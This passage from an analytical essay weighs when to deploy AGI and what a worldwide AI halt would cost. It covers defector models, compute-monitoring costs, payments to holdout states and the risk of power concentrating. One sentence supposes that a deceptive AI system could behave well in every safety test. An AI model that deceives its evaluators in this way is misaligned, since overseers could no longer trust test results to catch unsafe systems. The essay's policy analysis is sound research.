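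| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The delays are short even when the initial risk is high, because the level of risk at which to launch depends on how fast the risk is falling, not on where it started. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is about 19%. Starting at 99% instead of 50% adds only the six and a half years it takes to fall to 50%. A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast. It is also pointless when research is very slow, unless the initial risk is very high.

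The results depend heavily on the assumed death rate. An average of 40 more years of life corresponds to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so 22% of people now alive would die within ten years. At the current death rate of 0.75%, about 7% would. If the model used that rate, the best delay for a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. In practice, the best delay would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

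Bostrom also suggests that safety research may go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This plan is poorly suited to a weakest-link problem. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise have to control its use as well as further training. Someone could also leak or steal a finished system, and the pause would last only until a competitor caught up.

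The main objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Carlsmith calls ignoring them in this context "a morally glaring omission", and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not defend its viewpoint as correct, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. People alive today may not agree with the calculation either. Häggström was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead* and would gain more than most from an early cure for ageing, but he calls acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI could kill him before he is 65.

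### When a defector might build first

Binder's formula assumes that nobody else builds AGI during the wait. Suppose instead that each year there is a chance d that a defector does, and that a defector's system causes a catastrophe with probability q. Waiting another year now has two costs. The background risk costs b(1 − R), as before. The chance that a defector launches before the careful developers do costs d(q − R), because its system is more dangerous than theirs. Waiting stops helping when these costs equal the gain from research:

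rR = b(1 − R) + d(q − R), which gives R* = (b + dq) / (r + b + d).

In the earlier four-step example, a defector had a 0.5% chance of succeeding each year, and a success had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. With b at 0.1% and research cutting the risk by 10% a year, R* is 3.1%. If the risk starts at 20%, careful developers should wait about 18 years, compared with 29 under perfect restraint.

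In this example, launching immediately gives an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and waiting 18 years gives 91%. Waiting 50 years gives only 85%, although the careful developers' own system would be almost perfectly safe by then.

If the chance of a defector succeeding doubled every five years, the best delay would fall to about 9 years, and the careful developers would have to accept a risk of about 8%. Better enforcement therefore lets them wait longer and launch a safer system. Sharing safety research with possible defectors would also help by lowering q, although, as Binder warns, a safer system may tempt a defector to launch sooner.

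### Why the bill grows

There seems to be no published estimate of the total cost of verifying a worldwide halt. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals but assesses only whether they are technically feasible. As a rough guess, monitoring known data centres might cost about $18 billion a year. This assumes that monitoring adds 5% to the cost of renting all of the world's advanced AI chips, which is about $350 billion a year for about 20 million chips at $2 an hour. At Bostrom's earlier figure of $140 each, monitoring every person in the world would cost more than $1 trillion a year.

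Falling compute requirements would push the cost from the first figure towards the second. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring known sites and tracking new chips should remain feasible as the requirements fall, but will cost more because more actors will be able to break the rules. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Satellites reliably find sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Using public sources, Epoch AI has located sites that hold only 15% of the world's chips, but it was looking only for large sites. It has also traced more than three quarters of all chips to their owners.

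Scher and colleagues assume that methods improve threefold each year. At that rate, if 10,000 chips are enough to be dangerous today, about 120 would be enough in four years and one or two in eight. They doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Payments to reluctant states could grow even faster. Suppose a state values success at $1 trillion and can make one attempt a year, with a 1% chance of success. If an attempt costs $5.3 billion, the state's expected gain is $4.7 billion, so other states would have to pay it at least that much to refrain. After a 100-fold improvement in methods, an attempt would cost $53 million and the minimum payment would rise to almost $10 billion. If the number of capable actors grew from 5 to 125 over the same period, as in the earlier illustration, total payments would rise from about $24 billion to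 $1.2 trillion a year.

In practice, many of the newcomers would be companies that their own governments could police, and small states would often respond to sanctions. But payments can also lead a state to start a programme just to be paid to stop it. As with polio eradication, the last holdouts may be the most expensive to win over, and some may refuse money altogether.

### What governments would pay

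Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending large sums on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. If the measures cut the chance of one by only 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and a discount rate of 7% a year, that benefit is worth $646 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic.

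Most of that money would go to biological defence, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so $400 billion is not an estimate of a halt's cost. But their method gives an idea of what a halt could be worth. Under the same cautious assumptions, cutting the risk by a full percentage point over ten years would be worth about $6.5 trillion to the United States, or about $16 trillion with the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

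Either figure is far more than inspections would cost, but lost growth could cost a similar amount. If restraint kept American growth one percentage point lower for ten years, the lost output would be worth about $10 trillion at a 7% discount rate and $13 trillion at 3%. A halt that cut the risk by one percentage point would then cost more than it was worth on the cautious assumptions, but not on the others. If it cut the risk by five points, the benefits would easily exceed the costs on both.

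*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds a similar willingness to pay. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Even if future generations count for nothing, spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the scenarios Jones models, and the average justified spending across all of them is more than 8%. Spending is not worthwhile if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones assumes that AI development continues, so these figures are what people should be willing to pay for safety in general, and a halt would have to be weighed against other ways to reduce the risk.

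A worldwide halt protects every country, so none has to justify the whole cost by its own benefits alone. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. Each country would still prefer that the others pay. The United States and China are the most likely to pay the largest shares, because they have the most to lose if the agreement fails and the most influence over whether it holds.

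Shulman and Thornley also argue that voters in democracies will not support a government that demands extreme sacrifices for future generations. They list very cautious regulation of technology as one possible sacrifice, since people might miss out on cures for diseases. A halt of several decades would therefore be hard to sustain. On the earlier figures, concern for civilisation's survival justifies waiting 29 years under perfect restraint, but the interests of people now alive justify only about 10. Voters who care mainly about themselves and their families may want to end the halt long before the 29 years are up.

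### Power that is hard to take back

Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret research anywhere would be much more frightening than controls on chips. It could also have to cover many places. If the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years, which sixteen H100 chips could do in about two years. Nobody knows whether developers could train human-level AI with so little computation, but if they could, enforcers would eventually have to watch ordinary offices.

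Enforcement also tends to concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Carlsmith sees no neutral body that could do this between rival countries. To judge whether a new American system was safe, international inspectors would need to see its most sensitive methods, and the United States would expect those methods to leak to China. Governments could avoid this by sharing all their methods, approving nothing, or combining development in a single project. Sharing would help secret projects, and a single project would give whoever ran it control of the most powerful AI.

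Authoritarian governments could also gain, because democracies currently lead in AI and a pause would give others time to catch up. An agreement that froze every country's position would give no country an advantage, but Carlsmith expects that in practice democracies could lose some or all of their lead.

Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. In 2011 Germany suspended operations at its oldest nuclear power plants for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension turned into a complete phase-out. Opponents of an indefinite AI pause fear that it could become permanent too. If developers had to prove that a system was safe, they might never succeed, since a deceptive system could behave well in every test. Unused computing power and methods would also accumulate, which would make ending the pause seem more dangerous. Bostrom thinks a permanent ban is most likely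 under a strictly enforced worldwide agreement, because development could not continue anywhere else. But some moratoriums end. The biologists' halt of 1974 lasted seven months, and in 2017 the US government lifted a three-year pause on funding for certain experiments with dangerous viruses.

Supporters of a halt reply that a race concentrates power too. Scher and colleagues argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. Ord explains how this could happen in a 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. With steady progress, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. But if AI began to improve itself rapidly, the first laboratory to reach that point could effectively end up many years ahead.

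This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that racing would leave power where it is now. It is less convincing as a defence of a halt lasting decades, because enforcers would have new opportunities to abuse their power every year. Suppose enforcement has a 0.1% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as extinction. Adding that chance to the background risk shortens the best delay in the defector example from 18 years to 15. A much higher chance would make even a short halt hard to justify, unless the halt also made tyranny less likely once someone built AGI.

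Scher and colleagues propose limiting the danger through multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency. They note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, which end an agreement on a set date unless its members renew it. A sunset clause would make a ban less likely to become permanent by default, but it would also let restraint lapse if the great powers were on bad terms when the date arrived, as happened with New START in February 2026.
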